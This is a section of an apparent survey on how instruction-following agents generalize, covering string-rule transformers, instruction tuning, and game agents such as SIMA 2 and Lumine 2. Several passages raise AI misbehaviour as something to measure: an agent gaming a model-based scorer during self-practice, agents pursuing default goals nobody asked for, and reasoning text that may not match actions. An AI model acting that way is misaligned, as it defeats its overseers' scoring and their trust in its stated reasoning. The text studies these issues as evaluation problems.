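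A held-out combination can also be easier than it looks. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that many reported successes may come from how researchers built their benchmarks. It recommends checking the positions and pairs in which each part has already appeared. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) notes that in gSCAN, once the agent has identified the target, the route usually follows directly from the scene. Success in gSCAN is therefore evidence that the agent understands the command, but not that it can work out how to achieve an unfamiliar result.

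### A threshold in the number of instructions

An agent in a room can fail at a new instruction because it can't see or move well enough. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, avoided this by using only text. Each instruction was a rule for replacing letters, such as "change *an* to *o*", which turns "banana" into "boana". They trained small transformers from scratch on a million examples and tested them on rules that were not in training. The total number of examples stayed fixed, so more rules meant fewer examples of each.

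Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, although each rule had more than 3,000 examples, but those trained on more than 1,000 did so reliably, even with few examples per rule. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), a companion paper, puts the sharp change at around 400 rules. About 400 were also enough when some rules didn't apply to their strings and the right answer was to leave the string unchanged.

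Rules count towards the threshold only if the network practises them often enough. In one experiment, a few rules took up most of the examples. With 1,000 rules in total, a strong imbalance left too many rules with very few examples, and success on new rules fell sharply. With 10,000 or more rules, the imbalance made little difference.

Training on many rules did not make up for a lack of variety, however. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks only on rules with a special form, such as repeated letters or mirrored strings. Networks trained on a single, very restricted family failed on less restricted rules, and 500 rules or fewer were never enough. Mixing the families helped, especially with thousands of rules. The regression experiments had also found that both number and variety were needed, since models trained on many tasks from a narrow region failed outside it.

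The accuracy scores don't show whether a failing network applied an old rule or garbled the string. Researchers could check by applying every training rule to the same string and comparing the results with the network's output.

### Where instruction tuning flattens out

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on many tasks written as instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues ran the first large test of how the number of tasks matters, called FLAN, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They grouped more than 60 datasets by type, such as translation or reading comprehension, and tested the model on types they had left out of training. Average performance on three held-out types rose as they increased the number of training types to seven, and it had not levelled off by then. But the same training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out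 tasks, so the number of tasks needed depends on the model.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced a collection of 1,616 tasks. Each time the number of training tasks doubled, performance on held-out tasks rose by roughly the same amount. Going from 500 tasks to 1,000 would therefore help only about as much as going from 50 to 100, so the benefit of each added task shrinks steadily, with no clear threshold. Using more than about 64 examples per task brought little further benefit.

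Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, finetuned models on up to 1,836 tasks and found that most of the improvement came from the first 282. They suggested that the later tasks may have been too similar to the earlier ones, or that finetuning may mainly have taught the model to express what it already knew from pretraining. If the second explanation is right, 282 tasks were needed to bring out abilities the model already had, and learning those abilities took many more, which are hard to count because they are buried in the pretraining text.

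The string experiments support such a distinction, since a network trained from scratch showed a sharp threshold and had no earlier knowledge to express. Zhang and colleagues also trained a pretrained model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite algebraic expressions by a stated rule. With the total fixed at 50,000 examples, training on more rules again improved results on new ones. The model did poorly on this task before tuning, which makes it less likely that tuning only uncovered a skill it already had, though its pretraining data surely included algebra.

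When the model had to become good at one set of rules, replacing some of its practice on that set with practice on other rules improved its performance on harder expressions of the same kind, up to a point. Beyond that, it had too little practice on the set it had to learn.

### Many environments for language-model agents

Researchers have recently trained language models by trial and error in environments, which are programs that set problems and check the answers. *RLVE* (2025) compares collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, where each larger collection includes all the smaller ones. Four different models were trained on each collection and tested on 50 environments outside all of them. All four did better on the test environments with every larger collection. The setup was otherwise identical, so the extra environments seem to have helped, even though the models probably practiced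 less on each one.

The four sizes are too far apart to locate a threshold, and the results show no sign of a limit at 256. The held-out environments were new to this stage of training, but similar problems may have appeared in the models' pretraining text. A comparison with invented problems, whose rules appear in no earlier text, would better show how many environments a model needs to learn something new.

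A large number of environments can also contain few different goals. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) sorts training methods by whether they add more recorded attempts, more tasks or more environments. A coding agent that works in 300 software projects has 300 environments, but its goal in nearly all of them is to fix a reported problem. In *RLVE*, each new environment usually adds a new kind of problem, so the number of environments is closer to the number of goals.

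*EnvHarness* (2026) tests whether the choice of environments matters when their number stays the same. It modifies existing programming environments to target an agent's weaknesses, for example by forcing it to check its own fixes. With up to 300 environments from each source, the modified ones gave better results on a benchmark of real software problems than unmodified ones (52.1%) or automatically generated ones (50.4%). In XLand, too, choosing tasks the agent was ready to learn made a large difference.

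But the language model in this comparison never changed. After every 50 environments, the system wrote down two or three skills for the agent to look up later. The better result therefore came from at most 15 written skills. The system needed 300 environments to produce them, but the model could already understand and apply them because of its earlier training.

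## SIMA, Lumine 2 and other agents in video games they were not trained on

Commercial video games are a harder setting than a tabletop scene or a list of string rules, because a player can do many different things from the same spot. A player in an open-world forest might chop a tree, open the map, chase a deer or walk away. Games also differ in their graphics, menus and rules, so an agent in an unfamiliar game faces a new world even if its goal is as ordinary as "collect wood". Most of the tests below therefore change the world more than they change the goal.

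### Following instructions in about ten games

Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, introduced SIMA, an agent that follows instructions written in ordinary English in 3D environments. The researchers had more than ten environments available, including research simulations and commercial games such as Hydroneer, a mining game, and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player causes havoc as a goat. SIMA saw the same screen as a human player and responded with key presses and mouse movements, without access to the score or the game's internal data. The games kept running while it computed its next move.

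SIMA's goals were short. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it learned over 600 skills, such as "turn left", "climb the ladder" and "open the map". That is about 15 times as many as the 40 tasks in LIBERO's four standard suites, and SIMA's scenes are much more varied.

To test transfer, the team trained agents with one environment left out and compared each with a specialist trained only on that environment. On average, the agent did nearly as well as the specialist. But the specialist learned from recordings of only one environment, while the other agent learned from recordings of all the rest. A specialist with as many hours of recordings from its own environment would have been harder to match.

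Abi Raad and colleagues also trained a version of the agent without language. Its behaviour suited the games but was aimless. For example, it might gather resources when the task was to walk somewhere. Players of these games spend much of their time gathering resources, so that is a likely default goal for any agent that imitates them.

### How SIMA 2 learned to act

Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025), in *SIMA 2*, rebuilt the agent around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that also takes in images. The first agent, now called SIMA 1, had learned its language from scratch, so it knew only the words in its recordings' annotations. SIMA 2 trained in ten environments, of which three were research simulations and seven were commercial games. Training had three main parts:

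1. The network imitated recordings of people. Some players played freely and described their actions afterwards. In other sessions, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out.
2. It also imitated a smaller set of recordings to which a larger model, Gemini Pro, had added reasoning and dialogue that fitted the actions.
3. It then practised by reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program that checked for success.

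The two kinds of recording differ in how much the instruction matters. A free player who walks up to a tree with an axe will usually chop it down, so the description written afterwards only confirms what the scene suggested. A live instructor can ask for something the player would not otherwise have done. The reinforcement learning tasks could add more ambiguity, because people suggested several tasks for the same saved moment. With four equally likely tasks, the ambiguity is 2 bits, and an agent that ignored the instruction would pick the right task only a quarter of the time. In LIBERO's one-task scenes, a robot can pick the right task without using the instruction.

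The scoring also made accidental success less likely. In commercial games, a program checked for on-screen text confirming the task was done, and in many tasks the text had to stay there for several seconds. Some tasks allowed only a few actions after completion, so an agent that reached the goal by chance and kept acting would fail. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the training environments and came close to experienced players, though it was still weak at combat and gathering resources. The players had the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and often ran out of time.

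Bolton and colleagues kept only the saved starting points of these tasks, which they describe as held-out, out of training. The agent could already have been very familiar with a test instruction such as "gather wood".

Their demonstrations include less familiar commands. When told to "go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 wrote in its reasoning that this meant the red house, and went there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English, and it chopped down a tree when given an axe emoji and a tree emoji. In each case, the language model could turn a new command into one the agent already knew how to carry out. This lets an agent follow many more commands without increasing the number of things it can do. The demonstrations come without success rates, so they show that this can work but not how often it does.

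### Two games SIMA 2 had never played

The team kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of training. ASKA is a Viking survival game that entered early access in June 2024, so Gemini's pretraining text probably contained little about it, whereas people have written about Minecraft extensively. For Minecraft, the team used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark, covering combat, gathering and crafting, and ran each type in 15 randomly generated settings.

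In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could generally do only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 managed two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26.

Completing 26 of the 50 types is good evidence that SIMA 2 could do many different things in Minecraft, but not that it could do them reliably. An agent can complete that many types while succeeding in far fewer than 52% of its attempts. If one success in 15 settings is enough to count a type as completed, an agent with only a 5% chance in each attempt would complete any given type with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54, or about 27 of the 50 on average. SIMA 2's real success rate was higher than 5% on average, and probably varied greatly across types.

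Bolton and colleagues also tested experienced gamers who had never played these games. They gave the gamers written notes on the controls and rules, and counted only their first attempts, because a person learns a game's basics within two or three tasks. The gamers succeeded in about 19% of attempts on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and about 32% on 25 of the ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player, but warns against reading much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agents failed because they explored poorly.

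A third unfamiliar game, The Gunk, gave SIMA 2 a suction tool unlike anything in its training. The agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game with a person typing each instruction. It used the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen to work out that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

In all three games, the goals mostly resembled ones from training. ASKA has its own menus and graphics, but "pick up the sticks" is a familiar kind of request. The results are therefore strong evidence about new worlds but much weaker evidence about new goals. Using the suction tool comes closest to a new goal, but the instructions and on-screen prompts together described most of what to do.

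### What pretraining added and what the games added

SIMA 2 trained on a similar set of environments to SIMA 1, with only Space Engineers added, so a wider range of games can explain little of the improvement. Pretraining is the most obvious other explanation, but it was not enough by itself. Bolton and colleagues found that Gemini models with no game training nearly always failed, even after considerable work on their prompts.

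| Agent | Pretrained on | Trained in games | Success in the ten training environments | Minecraft task types completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | text and images | no | 3.2% | not reported |
| Gemini Pro | text and images | no | 7.0% | not reported |
| SIMA 1 | images | yes | about half of SIMA 2's | 2 of 50 |
| SIMA 2 | text and images | yes | close to experienced players | 26 of 50 |

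The simplest reading is that the agent got its knowledge of words, objects and what players usually do with them from pretraining, and learned from the games how to turn that knowledge into key presses. Neither alone was close to enough. Comparing SIMA 1 with SIMA 2 does not isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because SIMA 2 was also trained with added reasoning data and reinforcement learning.

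These results don't show how many games a pretrained model must train on before it can pursue goals in new ones. To find out, the team would have had to train copies of Gemini on one, three and ten games and test them all in ASKA. The agent in *Lumine* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, also started from a pretrained model that handles text and images, but it trained in only one game, the fantasy adventure Genshin Impact. It trained on 1,731 hours of recorded play, followed by 200 hours of practice at following instructions. Without further training, it then completed 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail.

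Training on one game was therefore enough to carry over to two others, but both are similar to it. Wuthering Waves is an adventure game in much the same style as Genshin Impact, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same developer. Kaneko (2026), writing in Japanese for the games site AUTOMATON, reports on a study in which 1,600 hours of Minecraft did not make an agent better at other games. Lumine trained for only slightly longer, and Minecraft allows a much wider range of activities than Genshin Impact. The agents differed in other ways, so the contrast proves little by itself. But it fits the results from regression and from written rules, where success on new tasks depended on how much they differed from the training tasks as well as on the amount of training.

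### What the game training cost

As mentioned earlier, Gemini lost some of its reasoning ability after training on games. If the benefit in unfamiliar games comes largely from Gemini's general knowledge, losing that knowledge would also make the agent worse at new goals. Bolton and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing some of Gemini's original training data with the gameplay. They then compared SIMA 2 with the original model on three benchmarks:

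| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative changes, so a score of 60 in mathematics would have fallen to about 45 after imitation and recovered to about 51 after reinforcement learning. The losses, between a twelfth and a fifth on every benchmark, are not negligible, though the team calls them minor. They are small compared with those of some robot policies, which lose the ability to hold a conversation.

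One way around the problem is to leave the harder thinking to a model that has not been trained on games. In another demonstration, Gemini Pro periodically watched the recent video and gave SIMA 2 short instructions. Given a diagram of how to build a campfire, the pair gathered the wood and stone, found the right menu and placed the fire. The new goal was "follow this diagram", but SIMA 2 received a series of simple commands much like those in its training. If a planner can always break a new goal down in this way, the agent carrying it out needs to have practised only such commands. It still has to obey each one, because a habit of doing something else at one step would make the whole plan fail.

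### Practice without human demonstrations

Bolton and colleagues also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without recordings of people playing. One Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable from the current position. SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the video and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The score depended on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team then trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeated the process.

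They first did this with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter and putting out the campfire. SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same model scored the practice and measured the improvement. The team had adjusted the model's scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, so the scores should reflect real skill to some extent, but the agent may also have learned to do things that this particular model gave high scores to.

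In the second experiment, the proposing model chose the tasks and could use the scores to return to skills the agent was bad at, which is how SIMA 2 learned to use ASKA's unusual crafting menu. The model can keep setting a task even if the agent always pursues the wrong goal on it, whereas a filter like XLand's could reject that task. When people later guided the agent through the game, it built a shelter within an hour and got much further than it had before the practice.

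By then, however, neither ASKA nor its tasks were held out from training. The experiment shows how easily a team can add training goals once models can write and score them, but this does not reduce the number of goals needed.

Models can now generate the worlds too. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind system, turns a description or an opening image into a photorealistic world that a player can move around in with a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 could often find its way to a named object in these worlds, though it had trained only on simulations and games. The team then had it practise tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it on tasks in generated countryside, such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the countryside tasks.

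The countryside worlds were new, but most tasks in both settings took the form "go to this object". A generator like Genie 3 can therefore produce any number of worlds without adding a new kind of goal. It also keeps no record of whether the agent has picked something up, so the scores again depend on a model that judges the video.

### Agents trained on many more games

Ten environments is a small number by recent standards. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. Automatically extracting players' actions from public videos made this scale practical. The network takes in the game's image and outputs button presses and stick movements for a game controller, without receiving any instruction.

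NitroGen is thus a very broad version of the image-only policy that Lian and colleagues used to test robot benchmarks. It fights in combat scenes and jumps in platforming scenes because the players in its training videos did. Where players pursued different goals in the same place, its input doesn't indicate which one to pursue. Training such a network on a thousand games instead of ten gives it a sensible default behavior in many more situations, but cannot teach it to follow an instruction to do something else.

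NitroGen's main result on unseen games also comes after further training, so it does not measure zero-shot play. When Magne and colleagues trained it on a new game, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a network trained from scratch. An increase of that size would raise a 25% success rate to 38%. Training on a thousand games therefore gave NitroGen a useful start for learning the next one, as training on 200 tasks did for Newt.

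*Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that takes its task as text. It trained on over 500 billion tokens (pieces of text, image or action) from games, websites and ordinary computer use, with the same keyboard and mouse controls for all of them. It succeeded about twice as often as the previous best agent on open-world Minecraft tasks.

In recorded play, the next action is very often the same as the last one, for instance when a player holds down a key to walk. A network can therefore predict most actions by repeating the previous one, and may learn to ignore the screen and the instruction. To counter this, *Game-TARS* gives each successive repeat of an action less weight in training. If each repeat counted half as much as the one before, a run of 20 identical actions would carry about as much weight as two separate ones. The moments when the player changes course would then matter far more,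 and those are also the moments when an instruction is most likely to affect the action.

### Lumine 2 and the goals a game displays

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, or about 75 hours per game, compared with about 40 for NitroGen. The agent works from the screen alone, remembers the last 24 seconds in detail and keeps a record of several earlier minutes. It is the first agent to finish the main storylines of large modern games, including Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23.

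Both of those games were in its training set, but it also completed the story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion it had not trained on. According to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), 14 of the 35 evaluation games were absent from training, and the agent made hours of progress in each. The 14 include Phantom Blade Zero and Honkai: Star Rail, which the first Lumine had also played without training on it. Kaneko (2026) notes that the agent's performance depended on the game and that it could be rather clumsy.

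Phantom Liberty is the easiest of these to compare with training. It adds new missions and characters but keeps the original game's controls, menus and style of combat. The agent must still find out what the story requires next and do it. A separate game such as Phantom Blade Zero is a stronger test of whether an agent can handle a new world.

In the main results for Lumine 2, the agent gets its goals from the game rather than from a person's written command. A story game usually displays the current objective as a line of text and a marker on the map. The goal is therefore on screen, and its ambiguity, in the sense of the earlier bound, is close to zero. An agent could learn the single general goal of following whatever objective is displayed, and finish hundreds of missions that seem to have different goals. This is still an impressive form of generalisation, because the agent has to read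 each new objective and work out how to meet it. But the results don't show what the agent would do if someone told it to ignore the mission and go fishing.

The agents in this group answer different questions, so their numbers of games are not comparable:

| Agent | Training games | Source of the goal | Evidence from unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | 7, plus 3 simulations | written instruction | 26 of 50 Minecraft task types |
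| Lumine | 1 | written instruction or the game's story | a five-hour chapter of another game |
| Game-TARS | many, plus websites and software | written task | not directly comparable |
| NitroGen | over 1,000 | none | up to 52% better after further training |
| Lumine 2 | 134 | the game's story, in the main results | a whole expansion, and hours of progress in other games |

### How fast competence has risen

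Untuned language models have also become much better at games. In 2025, Gemini Pro succeeded in only 7.0% of SIMA 2's short training tasks. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, placed four copies of a newer Gemini model in a freshly generated Minecraft world with one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon. Reaching the dragon takes a long chain of steps across three regions of the game. The agents divided up the work themselves, wrote 2,783 programs to control their players and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Nobody had trained them specially for Minecraft or written a plan for them.

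They died 605 times along the way. They entered the dragon's region after about 13 and a half hours, then took another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal it. They were evidently pursuing that task, since they kept returning to it for 13 hours despite dying so often.

The two Gemini results differ in more than the model. The 2025 test required quick reactions through a keyboard and mouse, while Faldor and colleagues let their agents write programs with a library made for controlling Minecraft players. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds that scores on game benchmarks are sensitive to this sort of software around the model. Lumine and Lumine 2 are a closer comparison because both play from the screen. In about a year, the series went from playing an unseen five-hour chapter to playing an unseen expansion and many unfamiliar games.

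The difference between collapse and incapacity matters more as agents become more competent. An agent that can't work a crafting menu can't fall back on crafting, so many of SIMA 1's failures in Minecraft were probably due to inability. Once an agent can play for a day without help, it can pursue almost any of the game's usual goals, including ones nobody asked for.

The Minecraft run cannot show whether Faldor and colleagues' agents would resist that pull. Defeating the Ender Dragon is the game's official ending and the subject of many guides, so the agents were told to do what they would most likely have done by default. A command that goes against the usual course of play, such as building a village without ever mining iron, would show whether they follow the command or the default.

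### Which goal a failing agent pursued

Like XLand's, SIMA 2's success rates measure only whether the agent did what it was told, not what else it did. An agent that fails to find a spider may have searched in the wrong place, collected wood instead, or walked into a wall. Bolton and colleagues say that agents failed because they explored poorly, which suggests that many were trying to follow their instructions. However, an agent that wanders about gathering resources can look much like one that is searching, and the paper doesn't report how often agents did either.

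Zou describes Lumine 2's failures similarly, reporting that basic control of the game is no longer the main obstacle and that recurring failures point to memory and to learning from recent experience. An agent that forgets what it has just tried and goes back to it fails because it lacks an ability. If it forgets its objective and takes up another activity common in such games, the cause is the same but the result is default-goal collapse.

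Researchers could measure the difference with tools they already have. Each automatic SIMA task has a program that detects success, so a team could run all of a game's programs on every failed attempt, much as robot researchers give each trial a faithful and a biased score. Suppose an agent told to gather stone fails in 50 of 100 trials, and the program for wood detects success in 30 of those failures. The team would then repeat the trials from the same starting points with a blank instruction. If the agent again collected wood in most of them, wood would be its default there. If it almost never did, something about the word "stone" must have led it to wood, as instructions sometimes led π0.5 to a different trained task. For videos that programs can't score, which human judges already watch five times each, the team could ask the judges what the agent seemed to be doing.

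In SIMA 2's chained tasks, the agent receives each new instruction after finishing the last one, so scorers could also test whether it ever carries on with the old task. An equivalent test for an agent that follows a game's story would be to give it an instruction that contradicts the marker on the map.

SIMA 2 also outputs some of its reasoning as text, unlike most robot policies. When it looked for a campfire in ASKA, it wrote "That might be a campfire. I'll go check it out" before walking over. Scorers could check whether the target in the text matches the one in the instruction, but they would still need to watch where the agent goes, because its actions may not match its reasoning.
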